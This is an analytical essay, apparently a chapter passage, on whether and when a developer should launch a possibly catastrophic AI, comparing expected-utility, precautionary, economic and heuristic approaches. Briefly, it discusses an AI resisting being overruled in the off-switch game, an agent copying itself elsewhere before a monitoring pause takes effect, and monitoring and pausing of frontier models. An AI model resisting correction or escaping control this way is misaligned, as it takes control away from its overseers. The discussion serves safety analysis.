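Researchers have also considered giving AI systems sets of probabilities or incomplete preferences. Developers often train AI by asking people which of two answers they prefer. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out that this forces people to choose even when they find the answers incomparable. If someone with a probability range of 0.1% to 10% is repeatedly asked whether she prefers launching or waiting, she may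 give different answers on different days. An AI that assumes her preferences are complete will then treat her as partly irrational, which gives it less reason to let her overrule it in the off-switch game. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want AI systems to allow for people having no preference.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesianism applies this idea to an AI's beliefs about the world. An infra-Bayesian agent can use hypotheses that each describe only part of the world and allow anything elsewhere, so it doesn't need the full list of possible worlds, which an embedded agent can't store. For example, it could learn that every second digit in a long string is 0 without having any theory of the others. Each hypothesis corresponds to a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected utility. Its update rule also tracks what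 would have happened if the evidence had been different, which prevents the kind of reversal that occurred with bets III and IV.

Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies ignorance in AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It gets its priors from a version of Solomonoff induction, which gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer program could express and more to simpler ones. Some of these programs stop making predictions, which leaves part of the probability unassigned. Other researchers have interpreted this missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, but Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could represent total ignorance about what happens next. The agent would then have a set of probability distributions, one for each way of filling in the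 missing part. They calculate its expected utility with the Choquet integral, which in this case equals the lowest expected utility in the set.

If the lowest possible reward is 0, the two interpretations give the same values, because the worst outcome is a reward of 0 forever, which is worth the same as being dead. They can differ when the lowest reward is above 0. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent chooses between two actions in every round. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the predictions stop before the reward arrives. Rewards in the first round count for half their value, those in the second for a quarter, and so on.

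Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If the end of the predictions means death, always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3. If it instead means ignorance, and every possible reward is 1 or 2, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 in every later round. Always choosing the risky action is then worth 4/3, so an agent that assumes the worst will choose it.

Wyeth and Hutter find some mathematical advantages in the second interpretation. For suitable utility functions, a computer can approximate the resulting values from below, which isn't always possible under the first. They also say that treating the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism about it. In their example, even pessimism doesn't make the agent cautious, because its list of possible rewards contains nothing as bad as death.

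## Does ignorance favour switching the system on or waiting?

A range of probabilities shows how little the developer knows, but she still has to launch or wait. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks ignorance itself is a reason to launch, while supporters of the precautionary principle think it is a reason to wait.

### Cowen's case for going ahead

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, points out that nobody who saw the first printing presses foresaw the scientific revolution or the writings of Lenin, and that nobody at the start of the fossil-fuel era knew where it would lead. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which means treating every specific scenario as unlikely, including extinction. He also thinks that long arguments about AI make people too gloomy, because it is much easier to describe how the world might end than how a transformed society would hold together,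 so disasters seem likelier the longer a person thinks.

A critic might ask Cowen whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He replies that staying on the ground isn't an option. Most living Americans have known only a period of American dominance without radical technological change, and he expects that stability to end whatever anyone decides about AI. He therefore thinks people should ask what they will gain from the upheaval. In his view, AI could make intelligence widely available, help with other existential risks and prolong America's lead, whereas a pause might let China catch up. He saw no chance of an international agreement. He thinks "we should take the plunge", though he supports AI safety research and has funded some.

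Scott Alexander answered Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander looks for a better argument in Cowen's essay and tests three candidates on an imaginary case in which astronomers see a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

History doesn't give us a clear default for the risk from AI, because we have no record of comparable events such as alien visits, and people can pick a reference class to suit themselves. One option is to assume that AI won't kill humanity unless there is strong evidence that it will, because hardly anything does. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since farming began, which suggests a risk near zero. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent species has replaced one of our ancestors about a dozen times, and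 the older species died out each time, which suggests a risk near 100%.

Cowen may mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possibilities, and so has a probability of about 1%. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or travellers who need uranium. Alexander objects that such scenarios aren't equally likely or specific, and that anybody can lower the estimated risk by inventing more of them. In the switch-on example, a hundred scenarios would put the developer exactly at her threshold. If she split the harmless ones until she had two hundred scenarios in total, her estimate would fall to 0.5% and she would switch the system on.

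The last candidate is to assign a probability of zero to any claim nobody can prove. Alexander says doctors reasoned this way early in the Covid pandemic, when they reassured people that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between humans.

Alexander put the chance of extinction by AI at 33%, which gives launching an expected utility of −32. He also suggests a probability of 50% for a claim about which we know nothing, such as "bloxors are greeblic". That rule has the same weakness as counting scenarios, because several rival claims about bloxors can't each have a probability of 50%. Alexander could answer that we do know something about AI, which is why he wants Cowen to give a specific argument for a low number.

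Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make p small. Ignorance should raise a confident optimist's estimate of p as well as lower a confident pessimist's, and with a threshold of 1%, nearly every estimate in between favours waiting. But he doesn't discuss Cowen's claim that there is no stable alternative to AI, which is a better argument for switching the system on because it can work even if p is high.

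Alexander's objection also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restrictions, since forecasts too unreliable to justify restrictions can't show that restrictions are needless either. Placing the burden of proof on those who want to restrict others is sensible when people can correct their mistakes or mostly harm themselves, but it is much harder to defend when one company's mistake could kill everyone.

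### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle comes in weak and strong forms. Under the well-known weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. An expected-utility maximiser can easily accept this, because she does not require certainty. She waits at p = 2%, although she thinks catastrophe is very unlikely.

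The Wingspread Statement, which scientists and activists wrote in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. If the developer has to prove that her system is safe, she will probably never switch it on.

Some proposals for AI are fairly modest by this standard. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* interprets their letter as applying the precautionary principle, in the sense of slowing down to learn more when an activity could cause irreparable harm.

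Goertzel's complaint about the retreat to "the risk is not zero" is a good objection to the strongest versions of the precautionary principle. A non-zero risk is too weak a reason to stop, because stopping has a non-zero risk too. The philosopher Neil Manson made the point with a deliberately silly example, the possibility that God punishes people who form their beliefs in order to avoid future harm. If a mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid an action, that possibility forbids taking precautions.

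Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle in 2006, in a paper that Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, call seminal. He took most of it from the philosopher John Rawls, who had asked when it makes sense to follow maximin and choose the option with the best worst outcome. For Gardiner, it makes sense if four conditions hold:

1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
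2. They care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.
4. The threatened outcomes are realistic.

The developer largely meets the first condition. She has no record of launches, and the median forecasts of the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of about eight. But if she can defend a range of 0.1% to 10% for p, she knows something about it, and using maximin would mean ignoring that knowledge.

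How much she cares about the gains depends on what success would bring. If success is worth +1 and catastrophe −99, she seems to care little about them, but those values are assumptions. Someone with a fatal disease that a successful AI could cure might care about the gain more than anything else.

Extinction is clearly unacceptable to her. But the argument for maximin also works only if the cautious option avoids unacceptable outcomes, and waiting may not avoid them.

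The requirement that threats be realistic is meant to exclude examples like Manson's. Cowen calls extinction by AI a "distant possibility", but the AI experts in the tournament gave it a median probability of 3% by 2100, and few people would dismiss a 3% chance of dying in an operation as unrealistic. This condition is awkward to combine with the first, because the developer has to know enough about the probability of extinction to call it realistic, but not enough to use it in a calculation.

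Even where all four conditions hold, maximin often leads to the same choice as expected utility, because a small gain and an enormous loss already make the threshold very low. *There is no core to precaution* denies that any single decision rule captures precaution. It describes a few careful practices in navigation and argues that nobody can rank them from weak to strong.

### When waiting is dangerous too

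The developer has so far given waiting a value of 0. Suppose instead that it has a probability q of leading to the same catastrophe, perhaps because a rival would launch a worse system. Waiting then has an expected utility of −99q, and switching on is better if

1 − 100p > −99q

or, rearranged, if p < 0.01 + 0.99q.

| Probability of catastrophe if she waits (q) | She should switch on if p is below |
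|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 1% | 1.99% |
| 5% | 5.95% |
| 10% | 10.9% |
| 15% | 15.85% |

If p and q were equal, she should launch no matter how high they were, since catastrophe would be equally likely either way and only launching offers a gain. Cowen's argument is strongest in this form, and it doesn't commit the fallacy that Alexander describes. But it requires p to be no more than about one percentage point above q, which someone who is radically agnostic about both can hardly claim to know.

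Maxmin expected utility, which chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest, doesn't always favour waiting either. If p may be as high as 10% and q as high as 15%, the lowest expected utility is −9 for launching and −14.85 for waiting, so she switches the AI on. If q is at most 9%, the figure for waiting rises to −8.91, so she waits. Whether precaution favours launching or waiting therefore depends on what one assumes would happen during the wait.

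The formula also assumes that launching removes the danger of waiting. Suppose instead that q is the chance of a nuclear war that her AI could not prevent, so that she faces the danger whether or not she launches. If the two dangers are independent, launching succeeds with probability (1 − p)(1 − q) and has an expected utility of 100(1 − p)(1 − q) − 99. This is above −99q only if p is below 1%, whatever q is. Only dangers that launching would remove can raise her threshold, so other dangers are a poor argument for switching on an AI.

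Rivals can also create the danger for one another. Suppose two companies have systems with a 5% risk, and the first launch determines the outcome. Each believes that the other will launch if it waits, so q is 5% for both. Launching is worth −4 and waiting −4.95, so both try to launch first. If each could rely on the other to wait, both could wait and get 0. Cowen's pessimism about international agreements therefore supports his conclusion more than his pessimism about prediction does.

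### Jones on growth and extinction

Some economists and philosophers have published fuller expected-utility studies of this choice. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simpler model, AI increases consumption by 10% for every year that people use it, and each year of use carries a 1% risk of extinction. They should keep using it as long as

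g > δ × v

where g is the growth rate, δ is the annual risk and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A typical American estimate values a year of life at about $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so v starts at about 6. The benefit of the first year is then 10% and the cost is 6%, so people should start. As they get richer, more consumption matters less to them compared with staying alive, so v rises. They should stop when it reaches 10.

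How long people should use the AI depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. People should then use the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accept a one-in-three risk of extinction in total. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up by 57% and the total risk has reached about 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year's risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, and they should never start.

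Jones's other model is closer to the developer's decision, because people face all the risk at launch. If they survive, growth rises permanently from 2% to 10%. He also considers an AI that immediately makes consumption infinite, and one that halves the death rate, raising average lifespan from 100 years to 200.

| Value of γ | Highest acceptable risk for 10% growth | For infinite consumption | For 10% growth and half the death rate |
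|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In Jones's model, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1% if γ is 2. Being dead has a value of 0, a year of life at today's consumption has a value of 6, and no amount of consumption can raise this above 7. Going from 6 to 7 would be worth a one in seven chance of death. But ordinary growth would provide half of the benefit anyway, once Jones discounts the future, so the acceptable risk drops to one in fourteen.

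Longer lives don't lose their value in this way. With Jones's discount rate, halving the death rate makes a person's expected future about a third more valuable, which by itself would justify a 25% risk. The most important assumptions are therefore how quickly extra wealth loses its value, which γ measures, and whether AI would help people live longer.

In the developer's terms, an acceptable risk of 4.9% means that catastrophe is about 19 times as bad as success is good, and 29% means that it is about two and a half times as bad. She assumed a ratio of 99, whereas Jones derives his ratios from assumptions about money, time and life.

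Jones calls his annual risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". He also points out that in his model, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think extinction is worse. Giving the future more weight by lowering the discount rate can either reduce or raise the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stays the same, but rises from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halves the death rate.

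His calculation leaves out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) cites his later paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the original model to include a pause. In 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code. With the corrected code, pausing was the best choice in some of the cases.

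### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and without great advances in medicine nearly everybody alive now will be dead within a century. Suppose people have 40 years left on average. If a successful superintelligence could keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 more years. Let x be the probability that launching kills everybody at once. Launching then increases average life expectancy if

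(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

This calculation counts only people alive today. If future generations also count, the loss from a catastrophe would be far greater than 40 years per person. Bostrom adopts the narrower view to study it and leaves the broader one to later work.

The 97% also depends on treating every extra year as equally valuable. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. In his later models, he makes each extra year worth less than the one before, using a γ of 0.26 from health research. Using the same γ in the simple calculation would lower the limit only to about 93%.

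Developers can usually delay a launch instead of cancelling it, so he also asks how long they should wait while researchers make the system safer. In most of his cases, the best delay is less than ten years. It is short when safety research moves very fast, because the danger soon falls, and also when safety research moves very slowly, because waiting achieves little. He expects this research to progress fastest just after developers have built the system, when researchers can study it directly. In many cases, he therefore suggests building the system quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

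How long the developer should wait depends heavily on whose interests she counts, as a simplified calculation shows. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the launch risk by more than the risk of dying during that year. For people with 40 years left to live, the annual risk of dying is about 2.5%. If the launch risk starts at 20% and safety research cuts it by a fifth each year, a developer who counts only these people should launch after three years, when the risk is about 10%. If she instead cares only about whether humanity survives, and puts the risk of extinction from other causes at 0.1% a year, she should wait 17 years, until the launch risk is below 0.5%. Both answers assume that a successful launch ends the other dangers.

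Bostrom credits Binder with a similar rule from 2021. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* argues that it is surprisingly easy for a risk of a few percent to be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

In another of Bostrom's models, the decision-maker doesn't know the risk. She gives equal credence to seven levels between 1% and 99%, which average 50%, and then receives test results. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, so a system with a 20% risk passes almost as often as one with a 10% risk. Still, one pass would lower her average estimate from 50% to about 20%, even if the system hasn't improved. Her best plan is then to launch earlier if the tests go well and later if they don't, rather than set a fixed date.

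*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has angered some readers. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing, and calls such a position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison to support going faster, even though the calculation ignores almost every moral and practical problem. The reply was that counting only existing people is one part of a more complicated moral view, and worth examining separately. That defence is fair, but it means that nobody should treat 97% as an acceptable risk.

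Bostrom denies that his models settle what governments should do. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, work might move to the military or to less careful countries, faster hardware might accumulate and cause a sudden jump when the pause ends, or a short pause might turn into a permanent ban. These are reasons to set q above 0, but they don't show how large it is.

### Acemoglu and Lensman on learning first

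Waiting can also be valuable because people learn while they wait. Suppose the developer's credence in catastrophe is 0.5%, so launching today has an expected utility of +0.5. If a year's research would detect 80% of dangerous systems and never raise a false alarm, and the delay would make success worth 3% less, waiting for the results has an expected utility of about +0.87. The 1% threshold therefore applies only if she has to choose between launching now and never launching.

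*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this idea to a whole economy. In the model, each industry can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. There is a 20% chance that the new technology has disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster takes 20 years to appear on average, and half of the industries already using the technology cannot give it up. The harm is one to five times the value of what they produce with it.

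Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one will happen. By Bayes' rule, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. Acemoglu and Lensman find that industries should adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least harm. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%.

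Oddly, a better technology should spread more slowly in this model. One reason is the assumption that the harm grows with the technology's abilities. The other is that with faster growth, more of the benefit lies in the distant future, so a short delay gives up relatively little of it. In industries where the harm would be smaller than the value of what they produce, a better technology should spread faster.

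They also explain that companies adopt too soon because each bears only part of the harm it causes. If the developer's company would bear a tenth of the loss, it values a catastrophe at −9.9 instead of −99, and its threshold rises from 1% to about 9%.

The slow adoption depends on assuming that harm is irreversible and that people learn by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same speed however few industries use the technology, but acknowledge that early use might teach them more. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution about an earlier version of their paper, makes the same point in favour of going faster. It adds that a rival country might have worse safety procedures, and that a regulator might push development into forms that are harder to monitor.

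The developer would learn little by leaving the system switched off for 20 years, because a disaster can't show up in a system nobody runs. She would have to learn from tests or from weaker systems. She also can't launch in only a few industries if the danger is that the system takes control of everything. The study supports waiting only if she has some way to learn during the wait.

### Does this sensitivity count against the theory?

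All three studies maximise expected utility, yet the risks they find acceptable range from almost zero to 97%. People disagree about whether future generations count, how much a longer life is worth compared with greater wealth, and whether waiting would teach us anything. The models are useful because they show how much each disagreement matters, which is hard to judge by intuition. A critic could object that the theory gives no guidance, since an economist can get any answer by choosing γ and deciding whom to count. This is a good reason to distrust anybody who quotes one of the numbers without its assumptions, but abandoning expected utility wouldn't avoid the problem. The maxmin recommendation also changes when the highest plausible value of q goes from 9% to 15%.

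The models are less helpful when people disagree about a probability that nobody can estimate. In Jones's first model with γ at 1, the best choice is to use the AI for 40 years if the annual risk is 1%, and never to start if it is 2%. A Bayesian who thinks the two equally likely can still calculate a best choice, which is to use the AI for about seven and a half years and accept a total risk of about 11%. Nobody who was certain of either annual risk would choose this. Her answer depends on giving the two risks equal weight, and she has no more evidence for that than she had for a single value of p.

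## What rules can guide the decision without a trusted probability?

The developer could look for a rule that doesn't require an estimate of p. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer studies heuristics, simple rules for making decisions while deliberately ignoring some of the available information. *Heuristics* (2015) recommends probability theory for risk and heuristics for uncertainty, where people may not be able to define the problem properly.

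### How ignoring information can help

In 2008, Google engineers announced a way to predict flu-related visits to the doctor from people's searches. They had tested 450 million algorithms and chosen one that used 45 search terms. It missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009, because in earlier years flu had peaked in winter. The engineers raised the number of terms to about 160, and between 2011 and 2013 the new version predicted too many visits in 100 of 108 weeks.

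Gigerenzer and three colleagues tried a rule that uses only last week's figure and predicts that this week's will be the same. From 2007 to 2015, the rule was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google's algorithm by 0.38, according to Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, an extract from one of Gigerenzer's books.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain such results by dividing a method's prediction error into parts:

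total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's predictions are off on average, over all the samples it might learn from. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to the next, and noise is the error that no method can remove. A flexible method has little bias because it can fit almost any pattern. But when data are scarce, it also fits random quirks in the sample, so its variance is high. Gigerenzer and Brighton show this by fitting curves to 30 noisy temperature readings from an imaginary place whose true pattern they knew. A very flexible curve could have matched that pattern exactly, but it predicted new readings less accurately than a curve too simple to match it.

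The same thing can happen with failure rates. Suppose a company has many ordinary AI designs whose true failure rates average 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and it has tried each design ten times. If it estimates each rate from that design's own record, its typical error is about 9.4 points, compared with 3 points if it assumes 10% for every design. Using a design's own record is more accurate only after about 100 trials.

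A Bayesian who knew how much the designs vary could do slightly better than either method by shrinking each record towards the average, which would reduce the typical error to about 2.9 points. The example therefore counts more against elaborate estimates from little data than against Bayes' rule.

Gigerenzer and Brighton also describe take-the-best, a rule for guesses such as which of two cities is larger. It checks clues in order of reliability and stops at the first one that separates the cities, such as whether only one of them has a football team in the top league. Across 20 data sets, it predicted better than multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs every clue, while using an average of 2.4 clues to regression's 7.7. But it did worse than a more elaborate version of itself in one artificial environment. Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that how well a heuristic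 works depends on how well it fits the environment.

The flu rule needs last week's figure, and take-the-best needs a record of which clues have been reliable, but the developer has no earlier launches to provide either.

### Heuristics for people who can't foresee the consequences

In *Heuristics for clueless agents* (2020), the philosophers David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen consider people in a worse position than Gigerenzer's forecasters. They start with the decision whether to get up early. Getting up early might help somebody write a book that people still read in two thousand years, and effects that large could matter more than everything else about the choice. But nobody can foresee these effects, and trying to model them properly would take years longer than the person has to decide.

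Precise probabilities don't help much in such cases, because the choice might depend on whether the chance of preventing some distant catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻¹⁴, and people can't tell such numbers apart. This objection is weaker for the developer, who only needs to know whether p is above 1%.

Thorstad and Mogensen suggest asking how to decide instead of what to do. They imagine Frank, who buys the shares that maximise his expected utility, but buys them because mysterious voices told him to. He makes the right choice by a terrible procedure. Someone can also know how to choose without knowing which option is best. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of the long-term effects. With $500, she should let a larger organisation decide or use a rough model, and she should do no research to decide when to get up.

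They list seven considerations that affect how much modelling is worthwhile. Three are the cost of deciding, the size of the stakes and how predictable the effects are. The other four concern errors in the model itself, and include how many assumptions it needs and whether anybody can test it against results.

For the developer, these considerations conflict. The extremely high stakes favour a detailed model, but she can't test the model against earlier launches, which favours a simple one. Thorstad and Mogensen think that people with large resources can probably do better with detailed models when the stakes are high, so on their account she has little excuse for a quick decision. They don't offer a formula for weighing the considerations, and their verdicts on the billion dollars and the alarm clock are intuitions, though very plausible ones.

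### What could show that a rule works?

People trust Gigerenzer's rules because researchers could compare their predictions with what happened. Nobody can test a rule for launching self-modifying AIs this way. Even a long history of other dangerous decisions would be misleading, because only people who had survived their decisions would be left to study it.

Researchers could instead try a rule in simulated worlds where they know the true risks, as Gigerenzer and Brighton did with their artificial environments. This would show which worlds the rule suits, but the developer would still have to judge which of them resembles her own. Researchers can also test the parts of a rule that people use often. For example, a company that pauses an AI whenever a monitor raises an alarm will soon learn how many alarms are false, though it may never learn how many dangers the monitor missed.

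With evidence this indirect, the choice between rules depends largely on what people have to assume in order to follow them.

### Robust satisficing

Herbert Simon's term "satisficing" means choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Robust satisficing means choosing an option that stays good enough across a wide range of possible futures. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a computer-based version called robust decision making. Analysts run a plan through a model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for what the failures have in common. Then they change the plan and test it again. Water agencies in the American West have used the method to prepare for droughts.

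A small version for the developer has nine futures, which combine three possible values of p (0.5%, 2% and 10%) with three of q, the chance that a rival causes the same catastrophe if she waits (0, 1% and 5%). Launching is worth +0.5, −1 or −9, depending on p, and waiting is worth 0, −0.99 or −4.95, depending on q. If she counts −1 or better as acceptable, each option is acceptable in six of the nine futures.

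The failures suggest a better plan, which is to wait but keep the system ready, and launch only if the rival is about to. If she always gets a warning in time, this plan is worth −0.45 at worst, so it is acceptable in all nine futures. If she gets a warning only half the time, the plan fails whenever q is 5%. A rival with the same plan might also mistake her preparations for a launch. The method has still been useful, because she now knows that better information about her rival is worth spending resources on.

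Its weakness is that her standard of "good enough" can determine the answer. If she requires at least +0.2, waiting is never acceptable, while launching is acceptable when p is 0.5%. The rule then favours launching, even though she has learned nothing new about the danger.

The result of counting futures also depends on which futures she includes. If she added 20% as a fourth value for p, launching would be acceptable in 6 futures out of 12 and waiting in 8, so waiting would look more robust. She can avoid this by judging how plausible each future is, but then she is estimating probabilities again. Water planners also have good models of rivers and reservoirs, while the developer has no comparable model of what her system will do.

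### Reversible steps

Another common rule is to prefer steps that people can undo and to keep later options open. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example. OpenAI had allowed limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, and the model failed in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access.

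The step was safe to learn from because the company noticed the failures while it could still stop the model. Whether a company can do this depends on how quickly it responds. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up a concern. In the most serious cases, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so an agent could keep running for an hour. If it needed ten minutes to copy itself to another company's computers, switching it off afterwards would not undo the step.

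A step can also become harder to reverse over time without anyone intending it. Once customers rely on a system and a company has dismissed the people who used to do the work, going back is expensive even if the off switch works. Waiting closes some options too, since a more careless rival may launch first.

The rule is most useful for choosing between two ways of learning the same thing. It gives the developer a good reason to try her system in a sealed environment before connecting it to the internet. But it doesn't settle whether she should take the first step she can't undo.

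### Weighing many arguments

Karnofsky, who distrusts literal estimates of an action's value, proposed in 2014 that people weigh several separate arguments ("cluster thinking") instead of relying on one long calculation ("sequence thinking"). A person who uses cluster thinking notes which choice each argument favours and gives more weight to the more reliable arguments, so no argument can settle the decision merely because it contains an enormous number.

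Like repeated safety tests, several modest arguments can together provide strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose the developer has a 10% credence that her system is dangerous, and finds three arguments for its safety, each three times more likely to survive criticism if the system is safe than if it is dangerous. If all three survive and are independent, her credence that the system is dangerous falls to about 0.4%. If they share an assumption and amount to a single argument, it falls only to about 3.6%.

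Limiting the influence of extreme arguments is harder to defend here. Suppose she gives 96% of her weight to views on which launching is worth +1, and 4% to one on which it is worth −99. The average is −3, so an expected-utility maximiser would wait. Someone who limits the influence of the extreme view might well launch. The limit is good protection against Pascal's mugger, but here it would lead her to disregard the most important warning.

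Karnofsky could answer that "avoid irreversible harm" is a point of view with a good record and should get a large weight. That seems right, but the decision then depends on how large the weight is, and cluster thinking provides no way to calculate it.

### Claims that other people can assess

The AI researcher Richard Ngo addresses the separate difficulty that people misunderstand one another when they allow for unknown dangers to different degrees. In his *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, one person says she has a 90% credence in an AI catastrophe, and her listener thinks nobody can predict the future so confidently. They argue about forecasting, both get frustrated, and he never hears her reasons. Ngo had the same trouble in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

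He recommends making claims that remain useful however much allowance for the unknown a listener expects. The speaker can describe her reasoning, for example by saying she sees very few ways for humanity to survive. This is easier to discuss than a flat prediction that everyone will die. When she makes a prediction, she can choose words that would still be accurate if she allowed for more or less uncertainty. If she gives a number, she should explain how much allowance it includes.

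The developer could follow this advice by reporting two numbers. Suppose she thinks the risk is 0.2% if her safety analysis is sound and 5% if it isn't. A regulator who is 95% confident in the analysis calculates a total risk of 0.44%, and one who is 80% confident calculates 1.16%. They disagree about whether she should launch, but they can see that the disagreement is about the quality of her analysis, which they can then examine.

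Commenters on Ngo's post doubted that the problem is mainly one of communication. One thought that people like Cowen really reject the whole way of reasoning, so careful wording wouldn't bring them closer to Yudkowsky. Another said his uncertainty makes him more pessimistic, because people who can't predict even the basic facts about advanced AI will struggle to make it safe. A third suggested naming the circumstances in which one's model would fail, which fits Ngo's advice.

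Ngo concedes that the disagreement sometimes affects what people should do, since someone who expects many surprises should prepare more for the unexpected. His advice helps a regulator compare estimates, but the developer still has to decide how much to allow for surprises.

### Policies that suit a range of estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of extinction are too unreliable for policy, so they want governments to choose measures that help across a range of risk estimates. They develop the proposal at greater length in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They emphasise resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Their "no regret" measures include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report accidents. A government can adopt all of them without deciding whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%.

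Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's other proposals don't pass this test. They favour competition and the open release of models, which they think will help if AI develops like earlier technologies, but they admit that these policies might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would still pursue them, cautiously and ready to change course. A reader replying to their essay on forecasts asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk turns out to be high, a question that matters for these two policies.

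In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan say that government actions need an especially strong justification if they restrict people before any harm has happened, burden people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypass the normal democratic process. Most of their argument is about criminals who misuse AI, where the developer only supplied a tool. A developer whose own system caused a catastrophe would be responsible for it, so the objection about burdening people who aren't responsible would not apply to her.

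Resilience also works only if enough people survive to recover. Measures that help at every level of risk don't necessarily settle what to do next. If better monitoring cut p from 2% to 1.5%, it would raise the expected utility of launching by 0.5, but the developer should still wait.

### Capability thresholds

Measuring what an AI can do is usually easier than estimating the chance that it will cause a catastrophe, so several developers have set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they take extra precautions. METR, which evaluates AI models, compared three early policies of this kind in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each developer would test its models during training and before and after deployment, and each policy included conditions for halting if the safeguards were insufficient.

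On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached "Critical", the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. As Help Net Security reports, OpenAI then monitored all of Astra's work that involved tools and applied its strictest controls to the model. The company estimated that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

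Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met when AI itself causes a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. This is close to the developer's worry about a system that builds its successor. But nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI. Suppose progress becomes 2.4 times as fast, but the company has also bought more chips. If the chips alone would have made progress 1.5 times as fast, AI accounts for a factor of 1.6, which is below the threshold. If the chips alone would have made it only 1.1 times as fast, AI accounts for a factor of about 2.2, which is above the threshold.

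Requiring a "sustained" doubling prevents a false alarm after one good month but also delays a real one. A company that waits a year to confirm that the doubling has lasted will by then have made two years' worth of progress at the old pace.

Thresholds also leave out the system's aims, so crossing one should lead to further investigation. A threshold can't replace an estimate of p, but the developer can use it to tell when a rough guess is no longer good enough.

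### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

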